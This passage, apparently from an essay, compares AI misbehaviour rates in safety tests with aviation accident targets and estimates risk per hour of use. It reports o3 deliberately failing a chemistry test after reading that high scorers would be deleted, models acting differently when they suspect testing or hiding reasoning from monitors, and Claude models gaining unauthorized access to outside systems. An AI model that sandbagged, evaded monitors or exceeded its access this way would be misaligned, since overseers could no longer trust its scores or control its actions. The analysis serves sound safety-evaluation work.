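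If the first ratio also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 5.7 per cent instead of 3.1, still far below the 39 per cent of Mythos 5. But nobody knows that it applies. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and breaks the rule in 1 per cent of those, but breaks it half the time when it suspects nothing. Its measured rate would be

$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 50\% \approx 3\%.$$

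No evidence shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. The example shows only that a system with a low average in tests can behave very differently outside them, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

Suspicion can distort tests of ability too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. A developer who relied on that score would have underestimated how close the model was to a capability threshold.

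Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding it. Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

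### From scenarios to hours of use

Aviation's target level of safety is a number of fatal accidents per flight hour. A rate of 3.1 per cent per scenario isn't directly comparable, because testers choose the scenarios, often to elicit misbehaviour. The rate measures how often the model misbehaves in those scenarios, without measuring how often such situations arise.

An incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, a rate of 1 in 47,000.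 It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, a rate of 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because models had little opportunity to gain such access in most of the added transcripts. The first search also missed the fourth incident, so AI developers share aviation's problem with under-reporting.

To get something like an aviation rate, a developer would have to estimate

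$$\text{serious accidents per hour} = f \times p \times m \times h.$$

Here $f$ is the number of tempting situations per hour of real use, $p$ is the chance that the model breaks the rule in one of them, $m$ is the chance that monitoring fails to stop it, and $h$ is the chance that serious harm follows. Suppose $f$ is one per 1,000 hours, $p$ is 0.031, $m$ is 1 in 10 and $h$ is 1 in 100. The result is $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, about six times aviation's overall vertical target of $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Only $p$ comes from a measurement, and the model may have suspected it was being tested. Multiplying $p$ by an average $m$ also assumes that models are no more likely to break rules when a monitor is easy to evade.

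A developer could check the result against experience more easily than aviation authorities can. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour would take about 600 million hours without an accident. Flights in Japan's domestic airspace would take almost 900 years to accumulate that many hours, but a million agents running continuously would take 25 days. The check would work only if every accident were noticed, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new model. The same million agents would work nearly 9 billion hours a year, so even at aviation's target rate they would cause about 44 serious accidents annually. If they were copies of one model reading each other's work, many of those accidents could happen at once.
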